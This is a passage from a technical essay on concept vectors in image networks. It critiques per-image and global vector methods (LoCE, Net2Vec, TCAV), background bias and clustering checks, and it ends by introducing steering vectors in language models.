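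Because the numerator depends on a single pair of vectors, one double-labelled vehicle can bring the separation close to zero even if the network distinguishes all the others. A large category also has more chances to contain a vector close to one from another category, and "car" has more images than any category except "person". Mikriukov and colleagues notice the same effect of size in a related measure, the overlap ratio. This is the share of one concept's vectors that lie closer to some vector of another concept than to any other vector of their own. Drawing equal numbers of images from each category would make both measures easier to compare across categories.

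All these numbers share a more basic problem, because a per-image vector is fitted to separate an object from its background and never has to distinguish cars from trucks. If a layer has strong channels for vehicles in general and weak ones for types of vehicle, the vectors for cars and trucks may be almost the same even though the activations differ.

DETR's last encoder layer is probably a case of this. Its per-image vectors mark objects nearly as well as those in the deep layer (mean IoU 0.64 against 0.68), but their purity is lower (0.22 against 0.48). In DETR's standard design, the decoder, which names and locates the objects, receives only the last encoder layer's output, so that output must still contain the information needed to tell cars from trucks. The low purity shows only that vectors fitted against the background don't capture this information. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest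 instead that connections from earlier encoder layers to the decoder bypass the last layer, but the standard design has no such connections.

One can test whether the activations themselves overlap by averaging the activation pixels inside each mask and training a classifier on these averages to separate cars from trucks. If the classifier succeeds on new photographs, the layer's activations differ between cars and trucks, however much their per-image vectors overlap.

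### Unusual images

To find unusual images of a concept, Mikriukov and colleagues add up the distances from each vector to all other vectors of the same concept and sort the images by the total. The images at the top of the list were of three kinds. Some had broken masks, such as a capybara with only its outline marked. Others showed only a small part of the object, such as a person's hand. The rest had unusual or difficult surroundings or poor image quality, such as capybara heads in front of other animals or blurred cats.

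The broken masks alone can justify the search, because people can correct them at once. When a cat is next to a dog on a sofa, however, the label is right and only the surroundings make the vector unusual. Such images may also be hard for the network, but Mikriukov and colleagues leave the comparison with the network's errors to future work.

Ranking images by summed distance can make a rare sub-concept look like a set of outliers. Suppose 90 images of near cars have vectors at (4, 0) and 10 images of distant cars have vectors at (0, 4), which is 5.66 away. The summed distance is 10 × 5.66 = 57 for each near car and 90 × 5.66 = 509 for each distant car. The ten distant cars therefore rank as the most unusual images, although each has the same vector as nine others. Deleting them as outliers would remove the group that per-image vectors were meant to preserve.

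The distance to the fifth-nearest car would avoid this. It is zero for both groups here, but large for a car with a broken mask that resembles no other car. With a Gaussian mixture, one can similarly look for images that have a low probability under every cloud. But some image always ranks first, so a high rank alone doesn't make an image unusual.

### Why a cluster may not be a sub-concept

Ward's method returns a tree for any data, including data without groups. If the vectors changed gradually as cars got further away, with no gaps, cutting the tree into three clusters would still produce near, middle and distant cars, which is the published result, but these would not be three distinct sub-concepts. The clusters could still look convincing, because dividing vectors spread evenly along a line into three equal parts accounts for 89% of their variance.

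UMAP adjusts its scale to the distance between neighbours in each region, so dense and sparse regions can look equally dense on the UMAP map, and the gaps between groups are a poor guide to the original distances. The BIC then gives the number of clouds needed to describe the map. Since each cloud is an ellipse, a single curved group may need three or four.

The distance groups may also come partly from the fitting procedure. Mikriukov and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, and the argument here is a deduction from their formulas, not a measured effect. The factor *f*(1 − *f*) in the loss, with *f* for the share of the photograph that the car covers, is 0.21 for a car that fills 30% of the photograph and 0.005 for one that fills 0.5%. Under plain gradient descent, the near car's weights would at first grow about 42 times as fast. AdamW cancels most of this difference, but size can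 still affect the vectors in other ways:

- A distant car covers only a few positions, whose activations also contain traces of the road, so its vector depends more on accidental details.
- A near car leaves only a strip of background, while the fit to a distant car has to exclude a whole street.
- AdamW's steps shrink as the values after the sigmoid approach 0 and 1, so the length of a vector depends on how quickly the fit separates the car from its background.

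Vector length matters because Ward's method uses ordinary Euclidean distance. The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) mark the same cells when the threshold is zero, but they are 2 apart, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.41 apart. Ward's method would therefore merge (1, 0) with (0, 1) first, even though they use different channels.

### Checking the clusters

The cheapest check removes the effect of length. One scales every vector to length 1 and clusters again. For such vectors *u* and *w*,

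$$\lVert u-w\rVert^2 = 2\,(1-\cos(u,w))$$

so Ward's method then groups the vectors by their cosine. If the near and distant groups disappear, they differed mainly in length.

Size-matched samples address the other effects. One can refit the vectors of near cars with a loss that counts only a small block of car positions, the size of a distant car. The photograph and its activations don't change, so if the new vectors move to the distant group, the small number of positions is the cause. If they stay in the near group, one can crop and enlarge the photographs of distant cars, run them through the network again and refit their vectors. If these vectors join the near group, this suggests that the network does respond to apparent size, although cropping also removes background.

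It also helps to cluster cars together with buses and boats. If distant cars group with distant boats instead of with nearby cars, the groups reflect size in general and aren't sub-concepts of "car".

To check whether the groups are stable, one can change the starting weights, the grid or a few pixels, refit and recluster all the vectors, and count how many pairs of images that shared a cluster still do. This check is especially important for DETR's deep layer, where the three groups of cars appeared, because its vectors had the lowest correlation (0.40) in the test with black and white pixels. The groups may still be stable, since averaging removes some noise, but this needs to be measured.

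One can test whether the groups are useful by forming them from half of the photographs and applying each cluster vector to the other half. If the groups represent distance, the near-car vector should have the highest IoU on new near cars and the distant-car vector on new distant cars. Mask size determines which new cars count as near, so the choice doesn't depend on which vector works best.

Finally, one can compare the clusters with what a single group would produce:

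1. Reduce the vectors to their 10 or 20 main directions of variation, because a few hundred images are too few to estimate the covariance of hundreds of weights.
2. Draw the same number of artificial vectors from one normal distribution with the same mean and covariance.
3. Cluster them in the same way and record how much variance the cut removes.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and see how often the artificial data do as well as the real ones.

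A clear difference rules out a single bell-shaped cloud, but not a gradual change. In one dimension, the best cut into three removes 81% of the variance of a normal distribution and 89% of that of an even spread, so an even spread would pass the test despite having no groups. Plotting each vector's position along the line between two cluster means against the size of the car helps distinguish groups from a gradual change. A jump at some size supports two sub-concepts, while a steady slope means the network represents distance on a continuous scale. Cluster vectors can still be useful in the second case, but the analyst then chooses how many to use.

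### Ten concepts under the same prompts

In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) study why removing one concept from an image generator often damages others. They wrote 50 prompt templates and filled each with ten words in turn: horse, pony, donkey, deer, dog, cat, bear, car, truck and castle. They then recorded activations from the middle of Stable Diffusion v1.4, halfway through generating each image. On a UMAP plot, each concept formed a compact cluster, with horse, pony and donkey close together and castle far from the animals. At first sight, these compact clusters seem to favour using a single vector for each concept.

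Wang and colleagues write that the map doesn't prove overlap in the strict sense, and they measure distances in the original space. The cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the mean activations of horse and pony was 0.16, while castle was more than 0.65 from every animal. They also calculated the share of a concept's activations that lie close to those of related concepts, meaning no further away than the median distance between two of the concept's own activations. This share was 0.27 for castle, compared with related concepts such as palace and fortress, but 0.81 for horse and 0.89 for dog. A concept can thus form a compact cluster and still overlap heavily with its neighbours. The values depend on when they are measured, and castle's share is 0.77 earlier in the generation.

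In the generated images, every concept appears in the same 50 prompt templates, so differences between the prompts can't produce the clusters. In MS COCO photographs, cars may form a group partly because they stand on roads, while horses stand in fields. Backgrounds could still affect the clusters in the generated images, because the generator may add a field to a horse and a hill to a castle, and the activations are averages over the whole image.

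The same design limits what we can conclude about sub-concepts from the compact clusters. Near and distant cars can form separate groups only if the prompts produce both, and racehorses will rarely appear if no template mentions a race. Cars in street photographs could therefore still form several groups. The compact clusters also consist of activations, while the LoCE work uses Ward's method to group fitted vectors, which contain the contrast with each background.

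If concepts look compact under matched contexts and scattered in ordinary photographs, some of the scatter may come from the surroundings. One could test this by adding two sets of templates to the generator, one for close-ups and one for distant objects, with the same settings in both. If the car activations then split into two groups, distance affects them even when the requested setting stays the same.

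## Separating the object from its surroundings

Each per-image vector is fitted against a single background, so two photographs of the same cat can give different vectors even if the network represents the cat identically in both.

### One cat, two vectors

To put numbers on Mikriukov and colleagues' example of the cat and the sofa, suppose a layer has three channels, which respond to fur, upholstery and long snouts. The activations are (4, 0, 0) for a cat, (1, 3, 0) for a fluffy sofa and (4, 0, 3) for a dog. If the cat lies alone on the sofa, the weights (1, −1, 0) give the cat a score of 4 and the sofa −2. If a dog lies beside the cat, it also scores 4, so the vector has to change to include a negative weight for snouts, even though the cat's activations are the same. With the weights (1, −1, −2), the cat still scores 4, and the sofa and the dog both score −2.

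A formula shows how far this can go. Let *o* be the mean activation pixel of the object and *b* that of its background. The LoCE fit starts in the direction *o* − *b*. If it stayed there, the vectors of two photographs would differ by

$$v_1 - v_2 = (o_1 - o_2) - (b_1 - b_2)$$

If both images show the same cat, the first bracket is zero and the whole difference comes from the backgrounds. The finished fit doesn't follow this formula exactly, but when two per-image vectors lie far apart, the cause may still be either the objects or the backgrounds.

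### Searching for an object in its context

This dependence is useful for finding photographs in which an object appears in a particular setting. One fits a vector to each photograph and sorts the collection by distance from the query photograph's vector. Mikriukov and colleagues give the example of a cat with a monitor behind it, which should bring up mostly other cats with monitors. Their query of a person playing baseball brought up people skiing and doing other sports, with no stadium visible. The network evidently grouped these photographs by something other than the most obvious setting, perhaps the pose.

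They don't measure how often the context matches. Their mAP scores depend only on the category, so a cat in a garden scores the same as a cat beside a monitor.

The mask also determines what one can search for. To find people with surfboards, one might fit a vector to a surfer, with only the person inside the mask. The board is then part of the background, along with the sea, which covers far more cells. The search will probably find people in the water and miss someone carrying a board across a car park. Including the board in the mask would help.

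### When a background looks like a sub-concept

The same dependence can mislead someone looking for sub-concepts. Suppose half of the cats in a dataset lie on sofas and half sit in gardens, and the network represents all the cats identically. By the formula above, the vectors still form two groups. An analyst looking at the photographs might call the groups "indoor cats" and "outdoor cats" and conclude that the network has two representations of cats.

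Some of the usual cluster checks would support the mistake. The groups would be stable after refitting the vectors, and each group's mean would work best on new photographs with its own background, sofa or garden. Comparing the activation pixels inside the masks is a better test, since identical cats would form a single group. But in deeper layers even these activations contain traces of the surroundings. The most direct test is to keep the object and change the background.

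### Three ways to replace a background

Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) did this for more than 50 concepts in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*. They took 20 concepts from PASCAL VOC and 50 from ImageNet-S50, a set of ImageNet photographs with masks. They used seven networks, the six from the LoCE work and the older classifier VGG16, and examined an early, a middle and a late layer of each. In every case they cut out the labelled object and put it in front of something new:

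- **A photograph of a scene.** The scenes came from Places205, a collection with 205 categories such as bedrooms, highways and rainforests.
- **A patchwork of scenes.** Eight random points divide the image into eight cells, and each cell shows a piece of a scene. One image then contains several backgrounds.
- **A generated scene.** A text-to-image model produced 100 images for each of several themes, including jungle, desert, outer space and abstract patterns.

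A new scene may already contain the object, which would make the mask wrong. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore discarded a scene if the object's category was among a ViT classifier's top five predictions.

For the main test, they fitted vectors to the original photographs and applied them to new objects in front of ten kinds of scene. They measured the change in IoU for each kind relative to the IoU for randomly chosen scenes, so a change of −10% means that an IoU of 0.50 falls to 0.45. The table gives some of the results for late layers, averaged over the seven networks. The first number in each cell is for the jointly fitted vector, and the second is for the averaged one.

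| Concept | Engine rooms | Indoors | Roads | Fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | −32.5% / −30.8% | −22.8% / −16.9% | −4.9% / −4.4% | +14.8% / +10.0% |
| Street sign | −19.7% / −11.3% | −12.9% / −8.8% | −9.7% / −5.3% | +9.5% / +3.7% |
| Park bench | −22.9% / −25.6% | −18.7% / −21.7% | −7.2% / −7.1% | +9.0% / +12.6% |
| Red fox | −15.4% / −15.8% | −10.0% / −12.7% | −0.9% / −2.4% | +3.5% / +4.8% |
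| Horse | −15.1% / −17.4% | −12.5% / −10.1% | −0.1% / +1.9% | +8.0% / +7.0% |
| Cat | −0.3% / −0.5% | +8.4% / +6.9% | +2.1% / +0.5% | −1.9% / −1.5% |

Engine rooms caused the largest drops, about 15% on average for the jointly fitted vectors of the 50 ImageNet concepts. Schwalbe and colleagues are more concerned about roads, because a car's camera has to find objects there. The IoU on roads fell for 55 of the 70 entries in the two datasets with the jointly fitted vectors, and for 53 with the averaged vectors. The mean change was small, however, at −2.4% for PASCAL VOC and −2.7% for ImageNet with jointly fitted vectors, and −0.5% and −2.7% with averaged ones.

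The paper's leading example is a wild animal on a road, but the large drops in IoU were for objects such as boats (−10.9% with the jointly fitted vector) and street signs. IoU fell by 2% to 3% for elephants and rose slightly for wild boars and cows. With only ten test photographs for each ImageNet concept, a change of one or two per cent could easily be chance.

### What a drop in IoU means

A background can make an object hard to separate for reasons unrelated to the concept. Engine rooms, which are full of pipes and edges, lowered the IoU for almost every concept, while fields, which are plain, raised it for almost all of them, including grand pianos.

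To explain the results for animals, Schwalbe and colleagues point out that a fox should be harder to pick out in vegetation than on a street. Since it was easier, they suspect that the vector uses the field as evidence for a fox. But with the jointly fitted vector, the fox gained 3.5% in fields while the average ImageNet concept gained 5.3%, so foxes did slightly worse in fields than expected from other concepts.

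Opposite effects of the same background are better evidence of a bias. Indoor scenes raised the IoU for cats and lowered it for trains, so the effect can't be explained by indoor scenes being harder in general. This does not necessarily mean that the vector for "cat" treats furniture as a sign of a cat. Furniture lies outside the cat masks in the training photographs, so the vector is fitted to exclude it. Furniture rarely appeared in the training photographs for "train", so fitting that vector did little to exclude it.

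Some drops in IoU come from wrong labels. IoU for potted plants in front of gardens fell 16.5% with the jointly fitted vector and 20.9% with the averaged one. Gardens contain real plants, and a vector that correctly marks them loses IoU because the mask covers only the pasted plant. Schwalbe and colleagues note a similar problem with chairs in indoor scenes. When they left out the filter, they found the same trends with generally lower IoUs.

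### Bias in the concept images or in the network

A vector can acquire a background bias in two ways. The concept images may show cats mostly indoors, so fitting the vector never requires distinguishing a cat from a road. Or the network may represent a cat on a road differently from a cat on a sofa. To tell these causes apart, Schwalbe and colleagues fitted new vectors to photographs with replaced backgrounds and tested them in the same way. If a drop disappears with the new vectors, the concept images caused it; if it remains, they take it as a sign of bias in the network.

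Training on replaced backgrounds improved the IoU on new replaced backgrounds, most clearly in early layers, and lowered it little or not at all on the original photographs. The IoU improved most for cows, dogs, dining tables, motorbikes and people. Some of these had shown only small changes in the test by background (for people on roads, −2.3% with the jointly fitted vector), so that test alone would not have revealed the whole problem.

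The repair worked about as well with one new background per photograph as with 32, and the patchwork was not clearly better than a plain scene. One background per photograph is plausibly enough for a global vector, because 50 photographs with one new scene each already contain 50 different backgrounds. This reasoning wouldn't apply to a vector fitted to a single image, which would have only one new background.

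A drop that remains in engine rooms is harder to interpret, because it may only mean that engine rooms are cluttered. To attribute it to the network, one would have to show that a concept still loses more there than other concepts do. The study reports results by background only for vectors fitted to the original photographs, so it shows that the concept images caused part of the bias but not how much, if any, came from the network.

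Schwalbe and colleagues also compared the vectors themselves and found that vectors for the same concept and layer pointed in clearly different directions when trained on different types of background. Per-image vectors differed far more than global ones, and averaging removed most of the difference. The comparison would be stronger with a baseline, such as the similarity of two vectors fitted to the same object against two backgrounds of the same type.

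### Jointly fitted and averaged vectors

In this study, the averaged vectors had a slightly higher IoU than the jointly fitted ones: 0.27 against 0.23 in early layers, 0.40 against 0.38 in middle layers and 0.48 against 0.45 in late layers. In the LoCE work, the averaged vectors had a lower IoU than the jointly fitted ones in every layer, by up to 0.34.

The change of loss may explain the reversal. Schwalbe and colleagues replaced the original Net2Vec loss, which can leave a fit stuck, with weighted cross-entropy. They also changed the grid and the number of training rounds, so the cause is uncertain. But the poor results in the LoCE work can't be an unavoidable effect of averaging.

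The averaged vectors also depended somewhat more on the background than the jointly fitted ones. For the PASCAL VOC concepts, their IoU was on average 13% higher on the original photographs than on random new scenes, compared with 4% for the jointly fitted vectors. One possible reason is that the joint fit had to exclude the backgrounds of all photographs at once, while each vector in the average had to exclude only the background of its own photograph.

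### Context in a global vector

Averaging doesn't remove the background from a vector. If each per-image vector were exactly *o* − *b*, their mean would be the mean object minus the mean background. If most of the cars were photographed on roads, the averaged vector would therefore include a subtracted road component.

A vector fitted to whole-image labels, as in TCAV, can contain the context with the opposite sign. If most of the positive photographs show a road, the road counts towards the concept. For example, in *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found that the concepts most similar to "sidewalk" in a ResNet-50 were bicycle, road and hedge. They suggest that hedge is on the list because many of the hedge photographs show a path or road beside the hedge.

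They call a vector entangled if it responds to a second concept as well as the one in its label. To study this under controlled conditions, they built Elements, a set of artificial images with four simple objects each. They can choose the colour, shape, texture and position of every object. They trained a small network on each of three versions:

| Version | Rule | Similarity of the vectors for "red" and "triangle" |
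|---|---|---|
| First | All combinations are equally common | No positive similarity |
| Second | Only triangles can be red | Slightly positive |
| Third | All triangles are red, and nothing else is | Almost as high as between two vectors for "red" |

The vector for "red" also had a negative cosine similarity with the vectors for "green" and "blue". Each object has only one colour, so the vector partly means "not green and not blue". A global vector therefore also encodes a contrast, but with the alternatives in the dataset rather than the background of one photograph.

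Entanglement can distort conclusions about the network. Colour is irrelevant to the class "striped triangles", but with the second version, the TCAV score suggested that red made the network more likely to choose this class. Nicolson and colleagues consider this misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. But the network could have used colour and still achieved perfect accuracy. In this version every red striped object is a triangle, so treating red as evidence would never cause an error. Testing the network on images of red striped squares could show whether it used colour.

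Here too, the result could come from the concept images rather than the network. Each concept image for "red" shows four red objects, in combinations that occur in the dataset. In the second version, these can only be red triangles. A classifier that separates them from random images could therefore use shape as well as colour, even if the network represents the two separately. Concept images with red squares and red circles would test this.

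### Position as part of the context

A vector for whole-image decisions has separate weights for each position, so it can also depend on where the concept appears. Nicolson and colleagues measure this dependence by calculating the length of the vector formed by the channel weights at each position. A map of these lengths shows which parts of the image affect the score most. When the researchers fitted a vector for "striped" to images with stripes only on the left, the large weights were also on the left.

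With stripes in all positions, the map was even only after averaging over 30 vectors with different random negatives, because each single vector favoured some positions by chance. The dependence on position can also be useful. In a network trained on classes such as "striped triangles on the left", the vector for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the score for stripes on the right often did not differ from chance. The network therefore reacted differently to the same texture in different places. Net2Vec and LoCE use the same weights at every position, so this kind of map would be uninformative for them.

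Nicolson and colleagues recommend three checks: fit the vector in several layers, compare it with the vectors of related concepts, and map its weights by position. They tried these checks on a network that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer. The classifiers for medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate when the negatives were random images. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the negatives were images labelled as lacking the concept, but vectors with opposite meanings, such as "regular" and "irregular" blood vessels, were then often each other's closest match. They suspect the shared negatives caused this, and they trust neither set of vectors.

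The position map helped with "dark borders", black bars at the edge of some photographs. The weights were large only at the top. Randomly flipping the concept images made the classifier more accurate, though the map hardly changed.

### Splitting the variance

One can measure how much of the variation in per-image vectors comes from the background. The following design is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented.

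1. Choose complete objects with clean masks.
2. Paste each object onto the same set of backgrounds, always at the same size and position.
3. Run every new image through the network and fit a vector to it.
4. Compare the mean vector of each object with the mean vector of each background.

Take two cars, two backgrounds and a single weight of the vector:

| | Road | Field | Mean of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
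| Car A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Car B | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Mean of the background | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The four values differ from the overall mean of 3.5 by 1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The squares of these differences add up to 5, the total variation. The background means differ from 3.5 by 1 and −1, and each is the mean of two values, so the background accounts for 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The car means differ from 3.5 by 0.5 and −0.5, so the car accounts for 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1. The background therefore accounts for 80% of the variation and the car for 20%.

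Moving from road to field lowers the weight by 2 for both cars, so nothing is left over here. If car B instead had a weight of 2 on the road and 4 in the field, the two background means would be equal, and the background alone would account for nothing. The cars would still account for 1, and the remaining 4 would come from particular combinations of car and background. The background can therefore matter even when its own share is small.

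For whole vectors, one adds up the squares over all weights. With *I* objects and *J* backgrounds, let *v<sub>ij</sub>* be the vector of object *i* on background *j*, *p<sub>i</sub>* the mean for the object, *q<sub>j</sub>* the mean for the background and *m* the overall mean. Then

$$\sum_{i,j}\lVert v_{ij}-m\rVert^2 = J\sum_i\lVert p_i-m\rVert^2 + I\sum_j\lVert q_j-m\rVert^2 + \sum_{i,j}\lVert v_{ij}-p_i-q_j+m\rVert^2$$

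The last term also contains noise from the fits. Noise enters the other two terms as well, so small tables are unreliable. In a two-by-two table, pure noise would on average put a third of the total in each term. With 50 cars and 8 backgrounds, it would put about 12% in the car term, 2% in the background term and 86% in the last term, so only car shares well above 12% or background shares well above 2% would be evidence of a real effect.

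The shares depend on the chosen backgrounds. A road and a car park will produce less variation than a road and a jungle, so the backgrounds should resemble those in the dataset of interest.

The object means *p<sub>i</sub>* can also be clustered. Every car has appeared on the same backgrounds, so differences between the means can't come from one car standing on a road and another in a field. If near and distant cars still form separate groups, their original backgrounds didn't cause the separation.

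### What pasting adds

A car pasted into a new scene differs from one photographed there. The cut leaves a sharp edge, or a thin rim of the old background if the mask is too large. The car may be brighter or sharper than the new scene, and it casts no shadow. A per-image vector could use these differences to separate the car from the background without containing any information about cars.

Schwalbe and colleagues argue that when a method classifies each position separately, only small patches need to look realistic, not the whole scene. Their argument is convincing for early layers of convolutional networks. In deep layers and in transformers, however, placing a car above a lake may change even the activations inside the car.

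The artefacts affect the three terms of the split differently. A trace shared by all pasted images shifts every vector by a similar amount and mostly drops out. A bad mask appears with its car on every background, which increases the car's share. A mismatch in lighting occurs only in some combinations and increases the last term. A difference between scenes, such as one being much blurrier than the others, distorts the background's share.

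One can check for shared traces by pasting a piece of wall or pavement into the same scene and applying the car's vector to it. If the vector marks that piece too, it probably detects pasting. Including such pieces in the fit, labelled as background, would keep the fit from relying on those traces. Another check is to paste cars from road photographs onto other roads and compare the new vectors with the original ones. If they differ as much as the vectors for a road and a field do, the pasting may matter more than the change of scene.

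## Testing whether the network uses a concept the same way on every input

A vector can detect a concept perfectly even if the concept has no effect on the network's output. Suppose two channels of a layer both respond to stripes, and the later layers calculate the "zebra" score as twice the first channel, ignoring the second. The weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) detect stripes equally well, so comparing them with labels or masks can't distinguish them. Raising each channel in turn can, because only the first changes the zebra score.

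### A small push along the vector

Let *a<sub>x</sub>* be the activations of image *x* in the chosen layer, and let *h<sub>k</sub>* be the function by which the rest of the network turns them into a score for class *k*. Kim and colleagues add a tiny multiple *ε* of a concept vector *v* of length 1 and measure how fast the score changes:

$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(a_x + \varepsilon v) - h_k(a_x)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h_k(a_x)\cdot v$$

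This directional derivative is the image's sensitivity to the concept. The gradient ∇*h<sub>k</sub>*(*a<sub>x</sub>*) gives the effect of each activation on the score, and its dot product with *v* adds up those effects along the concept's direction. A sensitivity of 0.1 means that a step of length 0.01 in that direction raises the score by about 0.001.

The TCAV score summarises the sensitivities of all images *X<sub>k</sub>* of a class by the share that is positive:

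$$\text{TCAV}_k = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_k(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

To check that the TCAV score reflects what a network uses, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image. Each network's training set had a different share of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where accuracy stays high only if a network has learned to use the picture. For cabs, both this accuracy and the TCAV score of the picture concept were high in all four networks. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. The score therefore tracked how much the networks used the concept for whole classes, but the experiment did not check this for single images.

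### A high score for dots on zebras

One of Kim and colleagues' tests on ordinary photographs shows why a single TCAV score is not enough. In a middle layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, "dotted" scored high for the class "zebra". They compared the mean score from repeated fits with 0.5 in a two-sided t-test, halving the significance threshold to allow for two hypotheses. The "dotted" vectors from that layer failed the test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was consistently the most important concept for zebras.

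A meaningless vector can easily get a high score. If the gradients for all zebra photographs point in nearly the same direction, almost any vector has the same sign of sensitivity on all of them, so its score is close to 0 or 1. We can tell whether the sign arose by chance only by repeating the fit.

But the t-test is easier to pass than it looks. With 500 fits and a standard deviation of 0.1 between them, a mean score of 0.52 is clearly significant, although the concept hardly matters. The fits also aren't independent, because they share the same positive images. Even if these images have nothing in common, their accidental features affect every vector. If each vector is a difference of means between equally large random positive and negative sets, two vectors that share their positive images have a cosine of about 0.5.

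Nicolson and colleagues compare the scores with those of vectors fitted to random images instead of with a fixed value of 0.5. For a fair comparison, each random "concept" should keep the same positive images across refits and be refitted as many times as the real concept.

### The second average

A global vector averages over the images used to fit it. The TCAV score adds a second average, over the images whose classification it is meant to explain. The score also discards the size of each sensitivity, though Kim and colleagues mention that one could use it too.

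Suppose a class has 100 images, 60 with a sensitivity of +0.1 and 40 with a sensitivity of −2. The TCAV score is 0.60, which suggests that the concept mildly favours the class. The mean sensitivity is (60 × 0.1 − 40 × 2)/100 = −0.74, which suggests that the concept counts strongly against the class. The table compares this class with two others that have the same TCAV score.

| Sensitivities | TCAV score | Mean | Median |
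|---|---|---|---|
| 60 at +0.1, 40 at −2 | 0.60 | −0.74 | +0.1 |
| 60 at +0.1, 40 at −0.1 | 0.60 | +0.02 | +0.1 |
| 60 at +2, 40 at −0.1 | 0.60 | +1.16 | +2 |

Replacing the score with the mean doesn't solve the problem, because no image in the first class has a sensitivity close to −0.74. Plotting all the sensitivities and then splitting them by sub-concept works better. If the 60 images show near cars and the 40 show distant cars, the TCAV score is 1 for near cars and 0 for distant ones. The overall score of 0.60 then mostly reflects how many cars of each kind the dataset contains.

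The images need to be grouped by something other than sensitivity, such as mask size, because sorting them by sensitivity and then reporting that the groups differ would be circular. One should also calculate each image's sensitivity with several refitted vectors. If the sign changes between fits, that image provides no evidence either way.

### Why one vector has different effects

Sensitivities differ between images even when the vector is the same, because the gradient depends on the activations. Suppose one channel *s* responds to stripes and another channel *b* to horse-shaped bodies, and the network calculates the zebra score as

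$$h = \max(0,\; s + b - 3)$$

A zebra in full view has activations (2, 3), so its score is 2, and a slight increase in the stripe activation raises the score at a rate of 1. A zebra half hidden by grass has activations (2, 0.5). These add up to less than 3, so its score is 0, and a slight increase in the stripe activation doesn't change it. The stripe vector is (1, 0) and the stripe activation is 2 in both cases, but the sensitivity is 1 for the first zebra and 0 for the second.

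Stripes can still affect the score for the second photograph despite the zero derivative, since raising *s* by 1 would raise the score to 0.5. A derivative describes only a very small step, so it helps to repeat the test with larger ones. However, a large step can produce activations that no real photograph would cause.

If the network is linear after the tested layer, the gradient is the same for every image. This is true after the last convolutional block of a standard ResNet-50, where the network only averages each channel over all positions and takes weighted sums. A concept vector then has the same sensitivity on every image of a class, so its TCAV score is either 0 or 1. Testing whether the network uses a concept differently from image to image therefore requires an earlier layer.

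The results can differ from layer to layer. Nicolson and colleagues fitted vectors for "striped" in a ResNet-50, and these were more than 96% accurate in every layer tested. The TCAV scores indicated that stripes favour the classes "tiger" and "leopard" in one late layer, but indicated no sensitivity to stripes in earlier layers. In the artificial Elements images, the vector for "cross" counted towards the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next.

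They measured how common such disagreements are by counting the layers in which a concept's score is higher than that of random vectors. Their consistency score is 1 if all layers fall on the same side and 0 if they are evenly split. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of 6 classes and 16 concepts in the ResNet-50. The layers were evenly split in only 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, respectively, but the score was 0.5 or lower in 23% and 14% of cases, which means that at least a quarter of the layers fell on the opposite side from the rest.

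Their explanation also bears on the choice between global and per-image vectors. Let *f* turn the activations of one layer into those of a later one. A vector *v*<sub>1</sub> in the first layer and a vector *v*<sub>2</sub> in the second have the same effect on every image only if

$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 \quad \text{for all } a$$

Let *f* be the function that maps one layer's activations to the next layer's. Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for a smooth *f*, adding *v*<sub>1</sub> in the first layer can have the same effect as adding *v*<sub>2</sub> in the next on every input only if *f* is a linear function plus a function that repeats at every step of *v*<sub>1</sub>. This is very unlikely in a trained network. When they adjusted *v*<sub>2</sub> for "striped" to match the two effects as closely as possible, a difference remained. Adding the same vector in one layer therefore changes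 the next layer's activations slightly differently for each image. A global vector in an early layer acts like a collection of per-image vectors in later layers, so whether a concept has one direction depends partly on the layer.

### No causal test of LoCE vectors

Mikriukov and colleagues evaluate their per-image vectors by how well they reproduce masks, form clusters, retrieve similar images and reveal outliers. None of these evaluations changes the network's activations, so they can't show whether the differences between the vectors affect its output. Nobody seems to have published a test yet that changes activations along vectors fitted to the masks of single images. The separate vectors for near and distant cars might correspond to two ways the network recognises cars, or to a difference that its later layers don't use.

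The test would not be difficult. A LoCE vector has one weight per channel, so one can add a small multiple of it at every position inside the mask. Let *g<sub>i</sub>* be the sum of the gradients at those positions in photograph *i*, and let *v<sub>j</sub>* be the vector from photograph *j*, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of photograph *i* to the vector from photograph *j* is then

$$S_{ij} = g_i \cdot v_j$$

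The following table gives the sensitivities for two invented photographs, including those for the mean of the two vectors, also scaled to length 1.

| | Vector 1: (1, 0) | Vector 2: (0, 1) | Mean vector: (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph 1, gradient (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Photograph 2, gradient (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |

Here, each photograph responds to its own vector and not to the other one. The mean vector affects both, but less strongly. With real photographs, this pattern would show that the per-image vectors capture a difference that the network uses. If each photograph responded equally to all the car vectors, the differences between the vectors would not matter to the class score. Any difference in sensitivity between the two photographs would then come from their gradients.

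Fitted weights are not ideal for a push because some may only cancel a distraction, as in the brightness example. One should therefore repeat the test with the difference between the mean activations of the car and its background, and with random vectors of the same length as a baseline.

### Steering vectors in language models

Researchers have studied the effects of averaged vectors most closely in language models. A language model processes text in small units called tokens, and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. Researchers can make a model more inclined towards some behaviour by adding a steering vector to these activations while the model writes its answer.

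A common recipe, contrastive activation addition, uses questions with two possible answers. One question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. For the behaviour "prefers immediate rewards", the positive answer *y*<sup>+</sup> is the 10 dollars and the negative answer *y*<sup>−</sup> is the 100 dollars. One appends each answer to the question *x*, records the activations at the answer token, and subtracts one from the other. The steering vector is the mean of these differences over *n* questions:

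$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i, \qquad \Delta_i = a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)$$

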